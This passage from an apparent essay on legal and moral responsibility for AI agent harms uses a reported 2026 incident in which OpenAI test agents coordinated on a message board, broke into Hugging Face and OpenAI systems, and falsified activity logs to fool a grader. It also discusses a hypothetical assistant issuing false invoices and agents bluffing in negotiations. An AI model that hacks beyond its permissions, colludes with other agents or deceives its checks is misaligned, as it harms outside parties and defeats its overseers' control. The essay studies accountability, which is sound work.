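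Few agents refused to join the attack, at least among those already on the board. METR looked at 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. The agents that joined reasoned that this would help the group cheat, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some also learned to falsify parts of their own activity records. In the cases METR saw, they meant to deceive the automatic grader, not a human reader.

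Early on 12 July, before anyone intervened, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators, and the attack lost most of its force. METR could not establish why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. The company had already reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but did not know whose they were. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

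Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

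The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's published chronology, however, puts the company's own alert first. Either way, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

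OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to stop the test. It reported that it had stopped all work with that family of research models by 23 July, ended training and use of the main one on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI later identified two measures that might have prevented the attack. It was already using monitors to read models' chains of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation, so the ones it had in July might not have done as well. In another experiment, adding the instructions and software used in its commercial products reduced the agents' tendency to break into systems more than 100-fold.

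The review also found that cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems had become more common over the training runs that led to the research model. In some cases, the training had rewarded this behaviour.

### What the outside investigators did not examine

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

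OpenAI also set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Several subjects were outside the agreed scope:

- the earlier incidents in training, and how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how OpenAI investigated the attack, and what it planned to change

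The METR investigation therefore provides good evidence about the agents but very limited evidence about the company. Most of what the public knows about who at OpenAI saw the warnings and what they did about them comes from OpenAI.

### Other incidents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic's disclosures presumably include the four break-ins described earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in July that a model had tried to break into the institute's test systems to find the answers to an impossible task, according to Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026).

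More has also come out about OpenAI. On 28 July it disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts at least a dozen further incidents that companies and outside researchers had disclosed by November. California alleges that some of these incidents involved a foreign government's health databases.

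California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is California's account of what OpenAI said in an investigation, and "lost control" could mean anything from opening a forbidden web page to another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News reports often called the agents "rogue". OpenAI prefers "misaligned", and attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. It calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. After California sued, an OpenAI spokesperson said the state seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,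 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It also blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI disputes these allegations.

Nguyen and colleagues, whose longer report was issued by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, object to "misaligned" as well as "rogue". They argue that both words draw investigators' attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers' decisions, which helps the company defend itself. They prefer "AI model hazards", by which they mean conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. In their account, the attack was part of a 64-day series of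 such failures, from the first signs on 26 May to the final shutdown on 29 July.

That account is misleading in its entry for the alert of 27 June, which mentions the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages even though METR's figures are for 8 to 13 July. The staff who let the June run continue had seen a message board, but there is no evidence that they had seen one on that scale.

Nguyen and colleagues also go too far when they call a model's outputs simply the result of human processes and decisions. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and some agents refused to join an attack that others joined. But they have good reason to say the agents could have been controlled, since OpenAI's own experiments with monitors and product safeguards also suggest this.

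OpenAI's two main points are in tension, because it is hard to call a problem unexpected if every major lab has identified it. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, its models had never solved those 198 tasks, and its staff had twice seen agents using a message board. OpenAI has a stronger case that the details were unexpected, because the agents escaped in July through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, after OpenAI had closed the earlier one.

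The agents were misaligned, and OpenAI missed chances to stop them, as it comes close to conceding. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a review published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

### Which version of the fundraising case is this?

OpenAI's own agents had bypassed its controls in May and June, so the Hugging Face attack does not fit version A, in which nobody had ever seen an AI system do anything of the kind. Version B requires the company to have taken all reasonable care. That is hard to argue, because OpenAI had suitable monitors and did not use them on a test of hacking ability.

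The known facts are closest to version C, in which the company's own tests had shown the problem and it went ahead without fixing it. In OpenAI's favour, it never released the research model, and it repaired the software flaw it had found before resuming the tests. But the agents it resumed with had the same tendency to look for a way out. The harm was also easier to foresee than in the fundraising case, because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, whereas the fundraising assistant's job was to write letters.

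The 27 June alert partly resembles version D, in which staff ignore alarms while the harm is happening. But staff investigated that alert, and the attack on Hugging Face had not yet begun. They acted on the 19 July alert the same day.

Several facts could change the judgment in either direction, and the most important is who knew what on 7 July. If the people who approved the restart had never heard of the message board or the earlier escapes, the company failed to communicate internally, and their own decision looks more like version B. If they knew and went ahead, the case is clearly version C, and it is worse if they also knew that agents had been using strangers' Hugging Face accounts in May.

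It also matters whether anyone had warned them. The newsletter attacksurfaceai cites media reports suggesting that OpenAI had been told its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. Nguyen and colleagues note that the company fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Neither point shows that a specific warning reached the people who restarted the tests.

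The dates and severity of the 80 alleged losses of control would also help show whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. It would be very hard to call the attack a surprise if dozens of them were serious escapes before July, but the list would add little if most were minor or came later. If other careful labs were running the same kind of test with no more monitoring than OpenAI, its precautions would look closer to ordinary practice, though ordinary practice can still be careless.

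## Is the AI the guilty party, or is nobody?

Anyone who calls the developers innocent must either blame the AI or accept that nobody did wrong and treat the harm like storm damage. Lawyers and philosophers have defended both positions, though hardly any of them meant to excuse developers.

### The case for convicting the machine

In Hallevy's direct-liability model, the machine itself is the offender. In *I, Robot*, Hallevy (2010) argues that a crime requires only a guilty act and a guilty mind. A spider can act but cannot form a guilty mind, so its bite is not a crime. Anything that has both is guilty, whether human, corporation or robot.

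It is easier to show that an AI committed a forbidden act than that it had the required mental state. A robot that swings its arm and hits a bystander has done what the offence of assault forbids. For the mental state, Hallevy defines knowledge as receiving facts through the senses and understanding them, and specific intent as aiming for something to happen. An AI's sensors supply the facts, its processors analyse them, and its program can have an aim and act on it. Feelings matter only for a few offences, such as hate crimes.

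The fundraising assistant looks guilty by these definitions. It presumably had records showing that the donors had pledged nothing, and it billed them to get their money.

The law excuses young children and some mentally ill people even when they do something forbidden on purpose, because they cannot tell right from wrong. Hallevy replies that most AI programs can analyse what is permitted and forbidden. A malfunctioning program might have a defence similar to insanity, and one infected with a virus a defence similar to intoxication.

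Hallevy's argument is weakest in its use of the word "understanding". His evidence in 2010 that machines understood anything was thin, and included a report that IBM scientists had given a program the thinking capabilities of a cat. The agents of 2026 are much better candidates for understanding. Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then reasoned its way into doing it, which in a human would look a lot like a guilty mind.

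### Intent without a mind

Later writers have mostly avoided asking what a machine understands and have asked instead when the law should treat its conduct as intentional. In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, Lagioia and Sartor (2019) ask whether an AI system can perform a criminal act, whether it can have the matching mental state, and whether it has the cognitive capacities that responsibility requires.

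*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) discusses the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a Swiss gallery displayed until the police seized the program and its purchases. The police returned everything except the Ecstasy. The program chose its purchases at random, so it can hardly have intended to buy drugs.

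Abbott and Sarch then imagine a harder case, in which a program is built to buy necessities for student rooms. It learns from its users that other websites are cheaper and that people understand "necessities" broadly, and it ends up buying Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. This example is very close to version A of the fundraising case.

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *'Hard AI Crime'* that a program like that could intend its crime. Their example is a trading agent whose owners tell it to maximise profit. It learns to manipulate the market by spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before they go through. Profit is a lawful goal, but under criminal law a person also intends the means they knowingly choose to reach a goal. The trading agent therefore intends the manipulation, even though nobody gave it a harmful aim. The same reasoning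 covers the false invoices.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay ran experiments to look for purposeful behaviour in AI agents. They asked an agent to build a web server and kept sabotaging the job with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a command that had failed. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents bluffed without being told to, for instance by inventing budget limits. Gervais and Nay think courts can sometimes infer a machine's intent from persistence and adaptation, as they do with a person.

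The server experiment is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, because a chess program also adapts to every obstacle without changing its goal, and nobody blames it for what it does. The bluffing is more relevant, because the agents chose to deceive in order to reach an ordinary commercial goal, as the fundraising assistant did.

Gervais and Nay list five factors that count towards treating a system's conduct as intentional: its initiative, its persistence, how far its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and the setting in which it works. Humans choose the setting and how far the design invites reliance, which suits the list's purpose of attributing the machine's conduct to the people behind it. They argue that if the law treats the conduct as inert, every human involved can use the system's autonomy as an excuse. On this account, the machine has a kind of intent, but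 developers cannot use that intent to clear themselves.

### Blame, deterrence and punishment

An agent can intend a harm without deserving blame for it, as when a toddler deliberately takes another child's toy. Nerantzi and Sartor hold that a blameworthy agent must also be able to respond to moral reasons, meaning reasons that concern other people's interests. In their view, an AI agent that maximises some quantity responds only to reasons that bear on that quantity. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime*, a research project due to produce a book in 2027 or 2028, similarly places AI agents between persons and things, as actors that may commit crimes intentionally but are no more culpable than children.

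This description fits a trading program better than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One of those agents refused to take part because the attack was "clearly unethical". Anthropic also greatly reduced misbehaviour in Claude by training it on examples that explained the ethical reasons for resisting temptation. So moral reasons, or at least sentences that state them, seem to affect what such agents do.

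But agents respond to moral reasons unreliably, since most of those METR examined joined in. How well an agent responds to them also depends largely on how its developer trained it. If the fundraising assistant has a poor grasp of why fraud is wrong, that is a weak reason to shift the blame from the company to the assistant.

Nerantzi and Sartor propose deterring AI agents instead of blaming them. They borrow from the economist Gary Becker, who in the 1960s described criminals as people who weigh what they could gain against what they could lose. If *G* is the gain from a crime, *p* the chance of getting caught and *S* the penalty, then the crime is not worth committing when *p* × *S* is greater than *G*. If the false invoices would bring in $10,000 and one such fraud in five is caught, the penalty would have to be more than $50,000.

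Critics of Becker object that real criminals do not calculate like this, and that it is wrong to treat people merely as objects to deter. Nerantzi and Sartor point out that neither objection applies to a machine that is built to calculate and has no moral rights.

Their idea is hard to apply to the fundraising assistant, because it runs on a language model, which has no explicit formula that a court could add a fine to. The assistant might take into account penalties for fraud that it reads about, but METR's finding that "Please do not cheat" made no difference to the rate of cheating is discouraging. The developer could make penalties count during training by giving a very bad score to every false invoice, but that just means fixing the faulty score that taught the assistant to send them. The Max Planck Institute project describes the only proper candidates for punishment as the humans who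 fail to build in a mechanism for obeying the law, or who delegate carelessly to their agents.

Hallevy is more willing to punish the machine and proposes an equivalent for each human penalty. Deleting the software corresponds to the death penalty, and taking a robot out of use for a fixed period corresponds to prison. Hallevy admits that fining a robot with no bank account is a problem, but points out that people once raised the same doubts about punishing corporations. The comparison is not very close, because a corporation has money and managers who want to keep it.

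Abbott and Sarch give the most careful assessment of the benefits and drawbacks of convicting an AI. They focus on "Hard AI Crimes", where a machine in effect commits the crime and nobody can identify a culpable human. A conviction could express public condemnation of what happened to the victims and have some general deterrent effect. They don't consider the idea incoherent, since courts already convict corporations for harm caused by defective procedures rather than by any one employee's wrongdoing.

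Against this, they cite conceptual confusion, the risk of sending the wrong message, and "spillover", meaning punishment that falls on innocent people connected with the system. They also worry about "rights creep", meaning that once the law treats a machine as capable of guilt, people may start to think it is entitled to rights. They conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for humans, possibly with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. That seems right, because if punishing an AI deters anybody, it probably deters the owner, who loses the use of it, and a court can make the owner pay more directly.

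### Which copy would be guilty?

Hallevy's robot is a single object, and deleting its software stops it from offending again. But the company behind the fundraising assistant may run thousands of copies of a language model at once, all with the same weights. Each copy starts a new conversation with whatever records someone has given it.

Suppose a court convicts the assistant. If the offender is the running copy that sent the invoices, it may have stopped existing when its task ended, and deleting what remains of it achieves nothing, because the company can start an identical one in seconds. If the offender is the set of weights, deleting them would prevent a repetition, provided nobody has kept a backup, but it would also destroy every copy that wrote honest letters to donors. Gervais and Nay note in one sentence that agents can shift into other instantiations, which makes punishment ineffective.

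Choosing whether to blame a model's weights or its individual agents would be awkward in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where some agents joined in and others refused. Blaming the weights would mean convicting the agents that refused along with those that attacked. Anyone who blames only the attackers has to explain why copies of the same model deserve different verdicts. The explanation would presumably be that they had read different messages, which is a weak basis for punishing one of them.

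OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack, which is roughly what Hallevy calls capital punishment. It did so without a trial, as a safety measure, and OpenAI bore the loss. A developer can and should withdraw a dangerous model whether or not the model is guilty of anything.

### Guilt is not a fixed quantity

Even if all these problems were solved, the developers could also be guilty, like the man who lied about the blanks in the gun. Hallevy, the best-known advocate of convicting machines, writes that criminal liability "is not to be divided, but rather, added".

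In one of Hallevy's examples, an automatic pilot is programmed to protect its mission. The human pilot sees a storm and tries to turn back, and the system treats this as a threat and kills the pilot. The programmer never wanted anyone to die. Hallevy would still hold a negligent programmer liable for negligent homicide, where the law has such an offence, and would also convict the system if it was more than an innocent agent.

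Moral blame works the same way. A burglar who walks in through an unlocked door is fully to blame for the burglary, but his guilt doesn't make the guard who should have locked it any less careless. In the fundraising case, the assistant would be to blame for the fraud, and the company for poor training, testing or supervision.

Looking for fault in the AI itself can also leave victims worse off. In American law, public figures who sue for libel must prove "actual malice". A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) points out that nobody can show a language model acted with it, and proposes holding the people and organisations that use these systems to objective standards of care.

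### The argument that nobody is responsible

The other way to defend the developers is to accept that there is no culprit. In the 2004 paper on responsibility gaps, Matthias reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. Nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, so its manufacturer and operator lack the necessary control.
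3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, when such a machine does harm unpredictably, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose wrong targets, and the more autonomous the system is, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. Sparrow thinks nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer.

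Neither philosopher concludes that developers can carry on with a clear conscience. As Krook summarises Matthias, society must either ban such machines or accept the responsibility gap, and Matthias thought that giving them up was unrealistic. Sparrow concludes more firmly that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be. A company that relies on Sparrow's argument after its system causes harm therefore has to explain why it released the system.

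Matthias's argument also fits current agents less well than it may seem to, because he was thinking of machines that change their own rules while they operate. The fundraising assistant's weights normally stay fixed after release, so the company can test the same model it will sell. It cannot test the model on every article the assistant might read, so its control is incomplete, but it has a good deal more control than Matthias assumed.

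Premise 2 is also ambiguous. A bus company cannot predict which driver will crash on which day, but it can predict that some of them will, so it checks brakes and limits working hours. Likewise, a company that could not have predicted these particular invoices may still have been able to predict deception of some kind.

### Answering for the release

The most direct reply to Matthias is that releasing something unpredictable is a choice, and the people who make that choice can be held responsible for it. Nerantzi and Sartor call this approach "foreseeable unforeseeability". A company that knows its agent may do harm in ways nobody can specify cannot excuse itself by saying the harm was a surprise. Gervais and Nay make the same argument by focusing on the decision to deploy rather than the moment of harm.

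Nerantzi and Sartor also point out that this reply has a limit. Almost every useful technology carries some risk that its makers cannot describe in advance, and society accepts many such risks because the benefits are greater. If the mere possibility of harm made a developer guilty, guilt would no longer depend much on fault.

So we have to judge the choice to release by what the company knew, what it stood to gain and what else it could have done. The same test applies to smaller choices, such as which permissions to give the agent, because a good reason for building an agent may not justify every permission. The hospital needed help with letters, but it is much less obvious that it needed a fundraising assistant with access to the whole web and the power to send invoices that no human had checked.

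Another difficulty is that no single person may have made the choice. Krook calls this the problem of "many hands", in which a company does something bad but so many people contributed that no individual is clearly responsible. For example, three managers might each have a decent excuse if one knows that the assistant sometimes lies in tests, another knows that it can send invoices without approval, and the third approves the release without having heard either fact.

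Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) offers a way to deal with such cases. List argues that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with goals and judgments that are not simply those of its members, and can itself be responsible under certain conditions. The company as a whole had both facts and could have arranged for someone to put them together. OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack may be a real example, since some of its staff knew about the agents' message board but the leaders who dealt with the breakdown of 5 July did not.

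List tentatively accepts that AI systems might also qualify as responsible agents one day, so defenders of the developers can use the argument too. But a company, unlike a language model, can already keep records, pay compensation, discipline staff and change its procedures after criticism, and it remains the same company while it does so. Group responsibility also does not excuse the individuals. A manager who hid the test results would still be to blame for that.

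Replying to Sparrow in 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. List similarly thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability.

A company can take on some parts of responsibility by agreeing to them. If it promises to investigate, explain, apologise and pay compensation, it owes those things even if the harm was a complete surprise. But signing a form cannot make it blameworthy, just as an innocent volunteer doesn't become guilty by offering to serve somebody else's sentence. There is also a danger that a company would pay a junior employee to take the blame.

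The gap looks smaller once we separate blame from the duty to repair. Bernard Williams, in *Moral Luck* (1976), described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but we would think it strange if he felt no more involved than a passer-by. He has reason to want to do something for the family. A developer whose system has taken money from donors is in a similar position, except that the developer was running a business and can usually afford to give the money back.

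A legal system can also compensate victims without finding a culprit. In his 1996 article *Liability for Distributed AI*, Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry" that would pay people injured by the unpredictable acts of AI programs. Victims would not need to prove that a particular program legally caused the injury, and nobody would need to decide whether the program was "responsible". Nerantzi and Sartor likewise say that a harm with no culpable human or machine behind it may be a tragedy, or a civil wrong to put right, without being a crime. They do not think a criminal court has failed if it convicts nobody in such a case.

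### Parents, animal owners and employers

People often compare developers to others who answer for beings they do not fully control. Sparrow uses such a comparison to defend programmers, arguing that blaming them for what an autonomous weapon does would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Adult children take over responsibility for their own lives, and nobody has shown that an AI system can. Parents also have far less control than developers, who can choose training examples to shape a system's dispositions, test it in thousands of simulated temptations, and postpone its release if the results are bad. Developers are more like the parents of a young child, who are expected to supervise, but those parents did not design the child for a commercial purpose or sell copies.

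The comparison with animals avoids having to find someone to take over the blame. Gervais and Nay note that animals have always pursued goals and adapted their behavior, and that the law has mostly placed the risk on owners and keepers instead of attributing intent to the animal. Morally, too, we blame an owner who knew that a dog bites and let it run loose, and we do not excuse the owner because the dog chose to bite.

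A dog's owner, however, did not make the dog. The hospital or whoever else uses the assistant is more like the owner, and the developer is more like a breeder who chose the dog's temperament. People have also lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what they can do. AI systems are less familiar, and one could read about a new kind of fraud and try it on several hundred people in one afternoon. A developer has less experience to go on than a dog owner, but for the same reason has less excuse for assuming that its system is safe.

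The best comparison for the developer of an AI agent that does office work is an employer. An employer gives an employee a broad task and some discretion, and often has to pay when the employee causes harm while doing the job. Gervais and Nay argue that greater autonomy normally increases the employer's liability, because the employer chose to delegate. By the same reasoning, a developer who gives an AI a lot of freedom is choosing to take a risk.

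The comparison fails because an AI agent differs from a human employee. An employee who invents invoices is a wrongdoer whom the employer can dismiss and the donors can sue. Employers are also entitled to rely, up to a point, on an employee's conscience, which parents and teachers formed long before the job began. With an AI agent, there is no second person to share the blame, and the developer trained whatever serves as its conscience. That makes it harder for the developer to claim betrayal.

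An employer may have to pay for harm an employee causes even if the employer did nothing wrong, so comparing developers to employers supports a duty to compensate better than it supports blame.

### The four versions of the fundraising case

Matthias's argument is strongest in version A, where nobody had ever seen an AI system do anything of the kind. If the company was reasonably careful about the known risks, it is fair to say nobody is to blame. Some harms are nobody's fault, so there is no need to blame the assistant just because the company isn't to blame. But the company chose to release a new kind of system, and it owes the donors at least an explanation.

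Version B is harder because the company knew that such systems sometimes turn to dishonest means. It cannot plead ignorance, so it has to defend its decision to release the assistant. If the assistant did enough good and the company really took all reasonable care, then the risk was acceptable, and it would be unfair to blame the company because it turned out badly. But the donors were harmed by a risk that the company chose to take, which gives them a moral claim on the company even if it is not to blame.

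There is no gap in version C. The company's own tests had shown the assistant inventing invoices, so the company could predict this kind of harm, and premise 2 of Matthias's argument is false. Even if the assistant had as guilty a mind as a human fraudster, the company would be like an employer who catches a bookkeeper forging bills and then gives them access to the donors. If the knowledge was spread across several departments, the company may be more to blame than any one of its managers.

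In version D the company also had control, because its staff could have stopped the assistant when the alarms went off. How the assistant came to send the first invoice matters less. Somebody who ignores an alarm is at least partly responsible for what happens afterwards, even if everything before it was bad luck. The staff might have an excuse if the system had produced hundreds of false alarms that week, but then the company would have to explain why it relied on alarms that nobody could use.

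## When does criminal law reach the developers or their company?

A prosecutor's chances against a developer depend heavily on the offence charged. The natural charge would be fraud in the fundraising case, breaking into computers in the Hugging Face attack, and some form of manslaughter if an AI system killed a patient. The same careless decision could make a developer guilty of manslaughter but not of fraud.

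### The developer's state of mind

Intention is the hardest state of mind to prove. A prosecutor would have to show that an engineer or manager wanted the assistant to send false invoices, or was practically certain that it would. People rarely write down their intentions, so prosecutors infer them from conduct.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, compares two American cases in which customers used a company's services for crime. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads website, edited prostitution ads to remove explicit wording and coached advertisers on getting past the site's checks. Two company officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx carried drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

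Backpage and FedEx had human criminals as customers, whereas the fundraising assistant acted alone. A prosecutor would still look for similar evidence. A manager's email asking for the false invoices to look more convincing would be like Backpage's editing. Continuing to sell the assistant after a few complaints would be closer to what FedEx did.

Knowledge is slightly easier to prove, because the developer need not have wanted the harm. American courts also accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge, which means deliberately avoiding learning a fact that would make one's conduct criminal. A manager who cancels a test for fear of what it will show might qualify, but one who never thought of testing probably would not.

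Some defendants have avoided conviction by blaming their computers. Kingston describes a British teenager accused of an attack that overloaded another computer system. The defence argued that malicious software had taken over the teenager's computer, launched the attack and then deleted itself, and the jury accepted that this might be true. A developer whose agent acted on its own would often have better evidence, since the agent's logs could confirm that nobody ordered the harm, although they might also show that staff had been watching the agent.

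Recklessness is the most realistic accusation against a developer who meant no harm. The prosecutor must show that the developer knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason. Just Security discusses three American cases:

- Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died when the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw and left it in place to save money. The jury acquitted the company.
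- After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. They charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service.
- Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and several people had told her to muzzle or train the dogs. A California jury convicted her of second-degree murder.

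*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses the Uber decision to show how liability can fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. Just Security concludes that prosecutors would need facts roughly as bad as those in Knoller's case, and that the risk for AI developers is currently low. OpenAI also had specific warnings before July, but they were about computer break-ins, and nobody died.

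A developer can be criminally negligent without having noticed the risk. Krook quotes the English test from *Bateman* (1925), which is whether the defendant showed "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it amounts to a crime. As the wording suggests, the test is mainly for cases where someone has died. A court could use it to convict the father who left a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table, but not a company whose assistant bills the wrong people, because fraud requires dishonesty and not just carelessness.

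A prosecutor would not have to prove any state of mind for a strict offence. Legislatures mostly keep strict offences for regulated activities such as driving and waste disposal, and fraud is not a strict offence. Krook wants new strict offences for developers whose systems endanger society as a whole, comparing them to chemical manufacturers that pollute rivers. Krook accepts that years of research have not stopped users from getting round safeguards, so a court could convict a company that had done everything it could.

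### Hacking and the Morris worm

In August 2026, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. The worm caused damage without further instructions from its creator, and an appeals court upheld his conviction.

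Some defence lawyers also think a prosecution is plausible. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a provision that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that OpenAI may have been reckless to test a model's hacking ability while its safeguards were off and it had a route to the internet.

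This argument has a serious gap because the provision requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to access Hugging Face's servers. Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers and released it on purpose, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents in, though not hard enough. Cohen and colleagues also cite a civil claim over a remote software update from Porsche that unintentionally damaged cars, but Porsche intended to send the update.

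English prosecutors would have a similar problem. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, someone can be guilty of recklessly impairing a computer, but only if they know that their act is unauthorised.

The US government has been inconsistent about such cases. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then in charge of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about cryptocurrency and similar assets, and about tools that other people misuse, so the remark hardly covers a company whose agents escape from its own test. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order may make prosecutors more willing to bring charges, but it does not change what they have to prove.

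### Natural and probable consequences

The second of Hallevy's three models would extend criminal liability to programmers who did not intend the harm. Kingston illustrates it with a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory. The robot was programmed for a good purpose, but it mistook a worker for a threat to its task and killed him by pushing him into a machine.

Hallevy borrows the model from American accomplice law. If two people plan a burglary and one of them assaults the householder, the other may be guilty of the assault too, because violence is a natural and probable consequence of burglary. Under the model, a programmer or user could similarly be guilty of an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of their program.

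Kingston points out that an accomplice must have known some criminal scheme was under way, as the burglar's partner did and the fundraising developers did not. Programmers without that knowledge may therefore not be guilty of any offence that requires it. They can still be guilty of offences based on what a reasonable person would have known, and of strict liability offences.

The model therefore adds little in the fundraising case, since a prosecutor could charge negligence or a strict liability offence without it. It is more useful against a gang that builds an agent to steal passwords and later finds that the agent has also blackmailed someone.

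The model has even less support in English law. Krook relies on *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), under which an accomplice could be guilty of a further crime they had foreseen as possible. But the UK Supreme Court held in *Jogee* (2016) that this rule was a mistake. Foresight is now only evidence that the accomplice intended to help with the further crime.

### Failing to act

The staff in version D did nothing when the alarms went off. Doing nothing is normally a crime only if the law imposes a duty to act, and Krook notes that English courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to act. Krook mentions a 1907 case about a car passenger who could have controlled the driver, and says a developer is not in the passenger seat when a user instructs a model.

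That fairly describes a company that has sold its model and can no longer see what it does. The staff in version D are much more like the passenger, since they receive the alarms and can switch the assistant off. But the passenger is guilty only if the driver commits an offence, and the assistant cannot commit one.

*Miller* (1983) is more promising for a prosecutor. A man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson, because someone who accidentally creates a danger and then becomes aware of it must take reasonable steps to deal with it. A court might not extend this rule from a fire to false invoices. Even if it did, the prosecutor would still have to prove dishonesty, but that would be much easier if the staff had read an alarm and left the assistant running.

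### Krook's count

Krook applies the law to five scenarios, each with four parties. These are the results for the pyramid scheme, the scenario closest to the fundraising case:

| Party | Act | Guilty mind | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Gives the agent a task | None | No |
| AI agent | Commits or coordinates the crime | Not applicable | No |
| Developer | Coded the agent | None | No |
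| Human tasker | Assists in the crime | Depends on knowledge | Depends on knowledge |

Krook assesses four parties in each of five scenarios and finds the party clearly liable in one of the 20 outcomes and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence.

The figure of nine out of 20 makes the responsibility gap look bigger than it is. Each outcome covers one party in one scenario, so another party may still be liable for the same crime. Five of the nine outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which Krook treats as incapable of liability in every scenario. Without the agent, the count is four out of 15.

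The total also depends on which scenarios Krook chose. In the pyramid scheme, the developer avoids liability because Krook assumes that the developer did not foresee the agent's behaviour. In the scenario about a criminal user, Krook says that internal tests could show that the developer knew of the danger, and lists the developer as possibly liable for criminal negligence. Including scenarios like versions C and D would add more findings of possible liability. Because the scenarios are hypothetical, the count cannot show how often real crimes would go unpunished.

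### Why the company escapes too

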